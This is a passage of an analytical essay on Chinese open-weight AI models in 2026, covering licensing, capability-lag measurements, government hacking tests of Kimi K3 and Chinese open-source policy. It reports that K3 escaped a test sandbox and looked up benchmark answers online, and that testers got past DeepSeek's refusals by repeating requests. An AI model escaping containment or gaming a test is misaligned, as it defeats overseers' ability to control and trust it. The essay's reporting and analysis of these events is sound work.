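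The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max handles shorter inputs than the version on Alibaba's API and, unlike that version, can't take images or video. Its licence also requires any company that earns more than $50 million a year from hosting the model, or from coding assistants built on it, to negotiate separate terms. Few users can run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters themselves, so most would use it through a hosting company. Hosting is supposed to pay for Alibaba's free models, and the clause lets Alibaba decide which large competitors can host this one. DeepSeek's MIT licence has no such clause.

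Alibaba then published a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on 26 August, describing it as an early preview of Qwen4's design (quoted in Willison, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, 2026). Outsiders therefore had an early look at the design of Qwen4-Max nearly three months before the model appeared, but they don't have its weights. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, says only that smaller versions will follow soon. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, found no mention of opening the Max weights in Alibaba's announcement.

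Shum's saying fits this record rather well if applied within China. Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that it was the highest-ranked Chinese model on a widely used index when it was released. Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 58 on the same tester's index against 60 for Kimi K3. It kept Qwen4-Max closed, and says that model beats Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at coding. Alibaba's charts are less favorable than that claim. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on one coding test where Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2, and the Korean post counts only four first places in sixteen tests. Three releases are also too few to establish a rule.

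Still, the pattern bears on Kokotajlo's claim that China has reason to keep publishing while it remains behind the frontier. His claim was about a country, and a firm also has to consider domestic rivals. Alibaba kept its best model closed even though it trailed American models on most of the tests Alibaba chose, apparently because a model can be worth selling without being the best.

Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, 25% less than Qwen3.8-Max, which anyone could download. Both models have 2.4 trillion parameters, but the number used for each token also fell by 25%, from 95 billion to 71 billion. If computing cost fell in proportion, Alibaba passed the saving on to customers and kept roughly the same margin. Keeping the new model closed doesn't seem to have let Alibaba charge more, at least so far, but it may bring in customers who would otherwise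 have gone to another host.

### Baidu and ByteDance

Baidu, the search company, moved in the opposite direction, toward open models. Its chief executive had publicly opposed open source, and the company published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024. In 2025 it published over 100 models and other files, including its Ernie 4.5 series, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) confirms that these included the weights of some flagships. The change followed R1, which made it much harder to sell a closed model that was no better than a free one. Baidu also benefits because developers who adopt Ernie are more likely to adopt its AI chips and its programming framework, PaddlePaddle.

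ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has kept its strongest models closed. Its AI app, Doubao, had passed 100 million daily users by December 2025, so the company doesn't need free weights to attract users, and anyone who could download the model behind Doubao could build a rival app. ByteDance does publish other useful work, such as a model that operates software by looking at the screen, a coding model and a set of difficult test questions. Its releases on Hugging Face rose eight- or ninefold in 2025, so counting releases would make ByteDance look like one of the companies that had switched to open models.

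The three companies work under the same government, which has officially favoured the spread of AI through industry, but each has a different mix of open and closed models that suits what it sells. This is good evidence that the firms were deciding for themselves, at least until the autumn of 2026.

### Closed for profit or closed by order

Qwen4-Max is a harder case because of its timing. In July 2026 officials held talks with Alibaba and ByteDance about foreign access to their models, and on 16 October the commerce ministry published draft export rules that include a threshold of two trillion parameters. Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion, appeared a month later without weights. Qwen3.8-Max is the same size, but Alibaba published it before the draft rules came out.

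I think profit is the likelier explanation. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.6-Max and Qwen3.7-Max closed before the draft rule appeared, for reasons journalists documented at the time, so the open flagship in August is the exception to explain. That release also came after the July talks, so the talks can't have produced a blanket ban. And the draft rule doesn't forbid anything yet. But a company might hold back a model because it expects the rule, or because an official telephoned, and from outside either would look much like a commercial decision.

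Other firms' behaviour would be the best evidence of whether there was an order. DeepSeek's founder says he sees nothing to gain from closing his strongest model, and Moonshot has built its reputation on open ones. If both stopped publishing models above some size at about the same time, an order would be the obvious explanation, because commercial decisions would vary between firms, as they did in 2025. A cluster of new open models just under two trillion parameters would suggest that firms were limiting model size to avoid the rule.

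Alibaba's next steps would also help show whether the closure was commercial. If it publishes Qwen4-Max after a rival overtakes it, as it did with Qwen3.8-Max, the closure was commercial. Alibaba still sells access to the model abroad through its API, and continued sales would be weak evidence of a commercial motive. A government that wanted to keep the model's abilities from foreigners would have reason to stop those sales too, though it might control only the weights. Alibaba also has shareholders in New York and Hong Kong, and would probably have to warn them about a licence requirement that affected its main AI product.

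The next test is whether Alibaba releases the smaller Qwen4 models it promised in November. These models attract the developers its cloud business depends on, and they should have well under two trillion parameters, so neither the profit motive nor the draft rule gives Alibaba a reason to withhold them. If Alibaba doesn't release them, something broader than its profit motive or the draft rule has changed.

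## Moonshot's Kimi K3: an open-weight model months behind the leaders

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly three trillion parameters, on 4 November 2026. This was nineteen days after the draft export rules came out and twelve days before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights. Moonshot evidently faced no general ban on publishing models of that size, which makes the commercial explanation for Qwen4-Max somewhat stronger. Officials could still have spoken to Alibaba alone, or changed their minds in those twelve days.

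K3.1 Pro is an improved version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, along with a technical report and, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the main infrastructure used to train it. Moonshot said in its launch post that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

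Moonshot released the improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its apps and API on 23 October. It kept K3's base and added much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task at once (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). It also made fewer false claims than K3 on Moonshot's own stress test, 8.3% against 23.4%.

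### Size, price and licence

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but, according to Moonshot's model card, uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Most of the parameters sit in 896 blocks, called experts, and the model picks 16 of these for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts. Moonshot stores each weight in about four bits, which comes to 1.4 terabytes, though Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the actual download as 1.56 terabytes.

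Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked AI chips. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. So although anyone may download K3, most people will use it on a hosting company's machines.

Through Moonshot's own API, K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Input that repeats text the servers have recently processed costs $0.30 per million tokens. Moonshot says over 90% of input in coding work qualifies, which brings the average input price below $0.57. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* compared the cost of completing one task in the tests run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. K3 averaged $0.95, which was less than the American model Fable at $2.75 but far more than DeepSeek's best model at $0.04.

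K3's licence is stricter than the one Moonshot used for Kimi K2 a year earlier, in July 2025. K2 had the MIT licence with one added condition, that very large products display the model's name. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. The limit applies to total revenue, so it covers every big cloud company, however little that company earns from K3. Alibaba's clause for Qwen3.8-Max counts only income connected with the model.

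### Other people's chips

Three days after announcing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. American export controls keep Moonshot short of chips, which it must divide between serving customers and training its next model. It ran two of its published benchmarks on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, after adapting one of them to the chip. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned chips as well. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work tuning the small programs that run on the chips. This is a modest real example of the AI-assisted AI research that drives the plot of AI 2027.

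Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told the magazine that publishing the weights opens up computing capacity that other companies have already built. When Moonshot has no capacity to spare, it loses no immediate income if a customer it would have turned away goes to another host. The host pays for the chips and electricity, while Moonshot gains users and developers who build their software around Kimi. Moonshot can also keep more of its own chips for training.

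Demand for Chinese models had been growing quickly even before K3. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, customers used models from the top American and top Chinese laboratories about equally in May. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese ones tripled, which would put the Chinese total about 1.8 times as high. The Economist adds that an American government restriction had made Fable unavailable worldwide for three weeks, which led many companies to try models available from several hosts.

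Under this arrangement, Moonshot loses the revenue to the host and may not win the customer back after it finds more chips. Hosts also compete on price. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model in July, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18. This casts doubt on Liang Wenfeng's claim that nobody else can run DeepSeek's models as cheaply as DeepSeek does, though the claim may still hold for the largest V4 model, which is presumably harder to host than Flash.

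K3's hosts behaved differently at first. On the day the weights came out, OpenRouter listed seven providers, and most charged exactly Moonshot's price. This may be because of the licence, which required large hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could have asked them for a share of the revenue or a minimum price. But one day's prices are weak evidence that the licence was the reason, because hosts might also have needed time to learn to run such a large model cheaply.

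The shortage of chips doesn't fully explain the decision to publish. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret and still sells the model through Amazon's and Google's clouds, so Moonshot could in principle have licensed K3 privately to a few hosts and used their machines. Moonshot had also promised the weights at the announcement, before it closed subscriptions, and had been publishing its main models for a year. Chan himself says limited computing power makes the open strategy more attractive but doesn't fully account for it. With its new licence, Moonshot seems to be moving towards a middle position, in which small users get the weights freely and large hosts have to negotiate.

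In AI 2027, China deals with the same shortage by moving its chips and researchers into one project. Moonshot's approach uses hosts' computers in many countries, including the United States, to serve customers but not to train its next model. The scenario's central data centre is mainly for training.

### Measuring the lag

AI 2027 puts DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain. Measurements of the real capability lag in 2026 range from about two to about eight months.

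Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient towards the open model, which counts as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of many random redraws of the benchmark results. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

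Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, shows the difference between the two rules. It scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so K2.6 had not caught up by the outright comparison. But Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two, roughly 148 to 159 and 151 to 161, overlap so much that the models would probably count as level under the lenient rule.

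The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that April. It judged the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with models only two months old.

CAISI used a method from the statistics of school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θ_i and each question *j* has a difficulty δ_j, and the chance that the model answers correctly is σ(θ_i − δ_j). The function σ is S-shaped and turns any number into a probability. When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI ran many models on the same questions and chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had chosen the tests in advance.

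V4 Pro's results varied greatly by test. On three mathematics contests it scored 96% or 97%, against 96% to 100% for GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. These contests no longer distinguish between strong models. On PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI wrote and has not published, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a partly private set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

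Many people read such results as a sign that open-model developers train towards the public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones and found a lag of eight to ten months on the private ones and four to six on the public ones. Epoch AI cites the same tendency as a reason its own estimate of four months may be too short. Z.ai had placed its June model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The tests being private can't explain the whole gap, though, because V4 Pro also did badly on a hacking benchmark built from public puzzles, with 32% against 71%. Some of the gap must come from the tasks being harder and longer.

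Artificial Analysis finds the smallest gap between open models and the frontier. K3 scored 57.1 on its Intelligence Index at release, fourth in the world, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows that by 1 September closed models held the top four places on the index and open models the next four, with the best open model three points behind the leader. The index's tests change between versions, so old and new scores are hard to compare.

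Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, therefore used the same tester's Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. He measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given score and the day an open model with that score had its weights released. K3's weights became public on 27 July, 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Moonshot's own benchmarks generally place K3 above GPT-5.5, so the results of two sets of mostly public tests differ slightly on which closed model K3 had matched.

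When its weights came out, K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind the leaders. No stronger open model had appeared by 3 December, when K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | best open model on each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by outright comparison) |
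| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | about 6 months |
| Mozilla | length of task a model can complete | about 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Some of the disagreement arises because the rows measure different things. Raschka's figures for 27 July and 4 November give the lag on the day an open model was released, when it is shortest, and the lag then grows by a day every day until the next release. Epoch AI averages over all days, including those between releases. CAISI tested a DeepSeek model from the spring, which is weaker than K3, a model from the summer. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of tests, and CAISI's approach seems the better guide to how a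 model will do on work its developer has never seen. If K3.1 Pro falls as much further behind on private tests as earlier open models did, its real lag at release was perhaps four or five months, not two.

Epoch AI and Raschka both point out that none of these figures include models that American companies have built but not released. AI 2027 accounts for unreleased models in its six-month estimate for DeepCent, so that estimate still looks reasonable for the gap between the laboratories themselves, but it is less useful as a guide to what the public can download. Liang's estimate of 12 to 18 months is far longer than any in the table.

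Mozilla converts the lag into task length, using data from the evaluator METR. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed model handles tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one. The difference may not matter to a customer with shorter tasks.

### K3 on the hacking tests

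On 23 July, four days before the weights came out, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint test of K3's ability to attack computer systems. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two main exercises.

The first was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is shown a flaw and has to write a working attack on it, earning credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32%, above the 24% of GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open model at hacking. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target machine. K3 never reached that stage in 41 attempts, while the best models reached it in 20 of 41 on average.

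The second exercise simulates a break-in at a company with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access and directions. The simulated company had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

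The comparison understates how useful K3 might be to an attacker. The testers switched off the American closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. CAISI had found much the same with GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but never refused when simply asked to build an attack on a given flaw. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, although none of 31 publicly known tricks for hijacking an AI agent worked on it.

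Stronger safeguards wouldn't solve this for an open model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a company can monitor users, block requests and ban accounts only while it controls access. Once the weights are public, the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse, which anyone who has the weights can often undo easily. The British testers didn't need to undo it in DeepSeek V4 Pro, because the model refused few requests and they could repeat those until it complied.

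AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have free access to similar ability. In July 2026 it estimated the lag on hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Lower prices also shorten the time defenders have. One full run at the simulated company cost about $85 with the Claude Opus models of the previous winter and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

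K3 is surprisingly weak at hacking for a model that is strong at ordinary programming. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested this was because Moonshot had trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, as American officials allege. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. The July scores fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that Moonshot had not yet trained the model much on hacking. K3.1 Pro's results slightly favour the simpler explanation, since the model gained the ability within three months once Moonshot added more training.

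### What Moonshot took out of K3.1 Pro

Before releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. It also trained a version that kept this material and compared the two on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
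| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cut removed only about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's gain over K3, but it doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limit of what freely available models can do, which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. By its own count it succeeded, because the released version scores below an open DeepSeek model that the full version would have beaten.

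Scott Alexander had expected fear of hacking to make companies like DeepSeek hold back whole releases. Moonshot instead published its new Kimi model on schedule with reduced hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the decision to growing worry about autonomous AI attacks. Moonshot had also been embarrassed in August, when K3 escaped from a sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run a model, and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

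Filtering the training material is probably harder to reverse than training the model to refuse, because whoever downloads the model has to teach it something new. But a well-funded group could try this by training the model further on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

Defenders gain from open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

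Moonshot's restraint does little about that problem while attackers can freely download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scores higher than K3.1 Pro. A single firm can choose not to release a more capable open model, but reducing the capability available to attackers would take an agreement among the Chinese laboratories or an order binding them all, and even that would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

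## What the Chinese government has said about open source, 2017 to 2026

An order of that kind would contradict nine years of official statements. China's cabinet, the State Council, endorsed open source in July 2017, before any Chinese company had a large language model to publish, and officials have repeated the endorsement in most of their major AI documents since. Almost none of this wording requires companies to do anything.

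### From the 2017 plan to "AI Plus"

In 2017 the State Council published a plan for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), a translation by DigiChina's specialists on Chinese policy, lists "Open-Source and Open" as the last of four basic principles. The drafters wanted companies, universities and research institutes to innovate together and share what they learned. They also wanted military and civilian researchers to use each other's results, so some of this sharing would take place only inside China. Webster notes that the Google paper behind today's language models had only just come out, so the drafters can't have been thinking of model weights. They also asked for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, and officials have used some version of that phrase alongside their praise of openness ever since.

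The State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) opens with a notice instructing provincial governments, ministries and other state bodies to carry it out, which affects what officials fund and approve. The plan isn't a law, and companies could keep their work secret without breaking any rule. Another of its four principles left the choice of technology largely to them.

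The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, ranks higher because the national legislature approves such plans. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) write in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that the plan supports open-source communities and wider sharing of software, hardware designs and datasets. They consider this support more than symbolic because five-year plans shape public investment and the work of local governments. Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each put millions into open-source AI, according to Luong.

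Officials also wrote two non-binding proposals mainly for foreign governments. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 included a line encouraging open-source AI. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 added proposals for cross-border open-source projects and shared resources. That summer, Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum that "China's innovation is open and open-source".

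In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions, which direct ministries and local governments to spread AI through industry, science and public services. They call for "a thriving open-source ecosystem". Stanford HAI highlights a more practical passage encouraging universities to consider open-source contributions alongside publications when they assess researchers. Such a rule might give a lecturer credit for publishing a model, but it does not directly benefit DeepSeek or Alibaba. A month later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, published a framework for technical standards that emphasized the risks of open-source models.

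### One sentence in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The National People's Congress, the legislature, approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, and on the same day it passed a law on how the state makes and carries out such plans. According to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), the law turns long-standing practice into a legal framework. Zhou Guangquan, deputy director of the legislature's constitution and law committee, describes a strict hierarchy in which local and sector plans must follow the national one. His comments appear in China Policy's *how consequential is China's new Planning Law?*

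A province that neglects open source is therefore on weaker legal ground than it was in 2021, although the new five-year plan requires very little. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the planners promise to "strengthen the open-source ecosystem and refine the mechanisms supporting its operations". The sentence ends a passage on chips, industrial software, factory automation and help for small companies. The section on AI models, which covers agents, robots and the search for general AI, does not mention open source. The planners seem to have viewed open source as a support for industry, and they made no promise about the most capable models. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) describes the plan's overall tone on AI as "remarkably subdued".

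### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi opened the World AI Conference in July 2026, the first time he had attended it in person. A speech like this has no legal force, but officials pay close attention to it because people throughout the Chinese system will quote Xi's words to support their side in regulatory disputes and to win grants, as Sheehan (2026) explains in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*.

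Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, made four points. In the first, on openness and growth, he told the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", then turned to industry without saying more about open source. In the second, he asked for AI that is "secure and controllable" and always under human control, with laws and monitoring systems to keep it that way. He also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security to put their own safety above that of others, presumably meaning the United States. His last two points were about respect for different civilizations and a larger role for the United Nations.

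Xi then made promises to developing countries for the next five years: 5,000 training places, AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. None of these commits China to publishing model weights. Near the end he spoke of AI's "staggering speed" and the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

Webster concludes that the government has embraced open models but has not yet decided how to balance them against security. Some observers thought the line about open source had settled the matter, but Webster gives the second point equal weight. Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, and China's main regulation on generative AI commits the state to equal emphasis on both.

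Sheehan, who has followed Chinese AI policy for years, also thinks Xi restated the existing position, but he gives more weight to what Xi left out. Open models are China's best selling point abroad, and much of the speech was a pitch to foreign countries, so he had expected a stronger endorsement if the leadership were fully committed. Xi concluded with an old saying that a wise man adapts to changes, which Sheehan takes to mean that the plan could change if the technology does. Sheehan describes his notes as a first draft, and a single omission from a diplomatic speech is weak evidence, but Xi had already begun to sound more worried about AI. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) reports that on 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword".

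The word "controllable" makes the speech harder to interpret. Sheehan explains that in the 2010s officials used it loosely to mean state control over the technology, from chips to software. In the early 2020s it also came to mean that people should stay in charge of AI systems, and officials now apply it to industrial machinery too. Open weights help with state control, because nobody abroad can switch off a model that a Chinese ministry runs on its own computers. They also make it harder to keep people in charge, because nobody can recall a dangerous model that others have already downloaded. An official could therefore cite "controllable" to argue for or against open release.

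Other specialists expect more rules. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of short comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says the speech was a sign that China wasn't ready to abandon open source. She also predicts more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, thinks Chinese leaders used to see the safety of the models themselves as a distant problem because the models were behind, but take it more seriously now that the gap has narrowed.

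### What the state gains from open models

Luong explains the industrial motive through two feedback loops. In the first, already seen with Qwen, developers adapt a published model and later models draw on their improvements. According to Luong, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a small model for describing videos, which ByteDance made by further training one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

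The second loop involves factories. A manufacturer uses a small model on a production line, which produces data that can't be collected from the internet, and that data makes the next model better at the job. Open weights make it easy to begin because the manufacturer can adapt a model without paying for a licence and run it on modest hardware. At one Guangdong factory, camera data improved quality inspection, cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Luong argues that American chip controls can do little about this because small models don't need the best chips.

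The second loop is less convincing than the first. A model on a factory's own computers sends nothing back to its maker, so the data improves other models only if the factory shares it. Luong quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". Data-protection rules also make sharing harder. The Guangdong factory saved a modest sum, but there is no sign that its data reached anyone else's model. The government has been trying to encourage data sharing, for instance by letting companies record data as an asset in their accounts. Microsoft also estimated that AI adoption in the second half of 2025 was lower in China, at 16.3%, than in the United States, at 28.3%, though its coverage of China was weaker.

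Planners are counting on something like this loop, whether or not it works well. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, wrote before the 15th plan was adopted that the leadership wanted AI in every sector of the "real economy", but that such an all-in embrace did not guarantee success.

China wanted to depend less on American technology before language models existed. In the early 2000s, the government funded Red Flag Linux, an attempt to replace Microsoft Windows. After losing access to parts of Android, Huawei contributed to OpenHarmony, an open operating system. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi pressed for better domestic chips and software for AI, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

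*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains what Chinese institutions gain from open weights. If a Chinese bank uses a foreign closed model, its data leaves the country, regulators can't inspect the model, and the supplier can cut off access. A domestic closed model removes the first two problems, but the bank still depends on its supplier. With the weights, the bank can run the model offline and adapt it to confidential data, as can a ministry or an army unit. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had adopted their own versions of DeepSeek's models, according to a report cited by Stanford HAI. Published weights also let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to the best Chinese models.

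This is a good argument for giving weights to Chinese users, but not for releasing them worldwide, since DeepSeek could supply banks and chipmakers under private contracts. The state benefits from worldwide release in other ways, through goodwill and the unpaid work of foreign developers in Luong's first loop.

Goodwill matters most in poorer countries. Xi made his promises as the World AI Cooperation Organization launched in Shanghai with 29 founding members. Cheung and Wang compare it to the development bank that China set up a decade earlier, except that the main benefit, access to models, is already available. They quote Zhang Huibin, a law professor, who expects countries that take the models to accept Chinese technical standards too, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". Stanford HAI points out that countries that get open models through a foreign company's cloud still depend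 on that company. Huawei already sells DeepSeek's models this way in South Africa. Sheehan suspects that China will do less for these countries than it did under the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas construction programme, because the government has less money.

### Whether policy led the firms or followed them

The dates suggest that officials supplied a general principle and that the firms later acted for reasons of their own.

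| Date | Government | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | AI plan makes open source a basic principle | no large language models yet |
| 2021 | 14th Five-Year Plan supports open-source communities | |
| 2023 | Xi's global initiative encourages open-source AI (October) | open Chinese models come to outnumber closed ones |
| May to September 2024 | | DeepSeek V2, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | premier invites DeepSeek's founder to a symposium | DeepSeek V3 and R1 |
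| June to July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Baidu's Ernie 4.5, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" opinions | |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech | Kimi K3, announced the day before |

Policy doesn't seem to have been decisive, because some firms stayed closed for years after 2017 and 2021. Baidu kept its models closed until June 2025, and Zhipu (Z.ai) still kept its flagship closed in 2024. Zhipu's product director, Li Zixuan, says R1 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous through an open model and still earn money from its API. He also told ChinaTalk that an American customer wouldn't accept a Chinese company's API, so Zhipu had to be open to enter that market. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before V3 made it well known.

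Luong gives policy more credit. From 2022 to 2025, the number of open Chinese models grew more than tenfold, from 32 to 337, while the number of open American models grew less than threefold, from 213 to 622. But China started from a very low base, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Many Chinese laboratories also began by building on Llama, so some of the growth came from the American company Meta's decision to publish that model's weights.

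Jin and colleagues suggest that American policy mattered as well. They tracked forks, the personal copies that programmers make of a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, around major American policy events such as chip controls. Forks rose by 0.143 per project per week for language-model projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. This fits the idea that the controls made open models more attractive, but forks reflect programmers' interest and don't show why a company released its weights. It is also hard to separate the effect of the controls from that of ChatGPT, which came out a month after the first big chip controls and would have increased interest in language models anyway.

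The state did help indirectly, by paying for much of the education and research that trained the engineers and for some of the computing infrastructure. Official support for open models specifically, rather than open source in general, came mostly after R1 succeeded. By July 2025 the State Council's information office was boasting that China had released 1,509 open models, more than the United States. That is several times the total Luong took from Epoch AI's database, probably partly because some tallies count adapted versions as separate models.

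### Why officials haven't stopped the releases

Chinese firms began releasing open-weight models largely on their own initiative, so the government's main decision has been whether to let them continue. Webster is sure that it could stop them, by law or otherwise. He infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He also considers whether any of three dangers might change their minds, and why they may feel able to wait.

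Webster thinks political dissent, which outsiders often mention, is an unlikely trigger. A dissident in China has to pass several identity checks under surveillance to reach many people online, and the published models already have some political censorship trained into them. Webster also counts hardware costs as an obstacle. Foreign hosts rent out the same models cheaply, but a dissident would still have to spread the results on platforms that the state watches.

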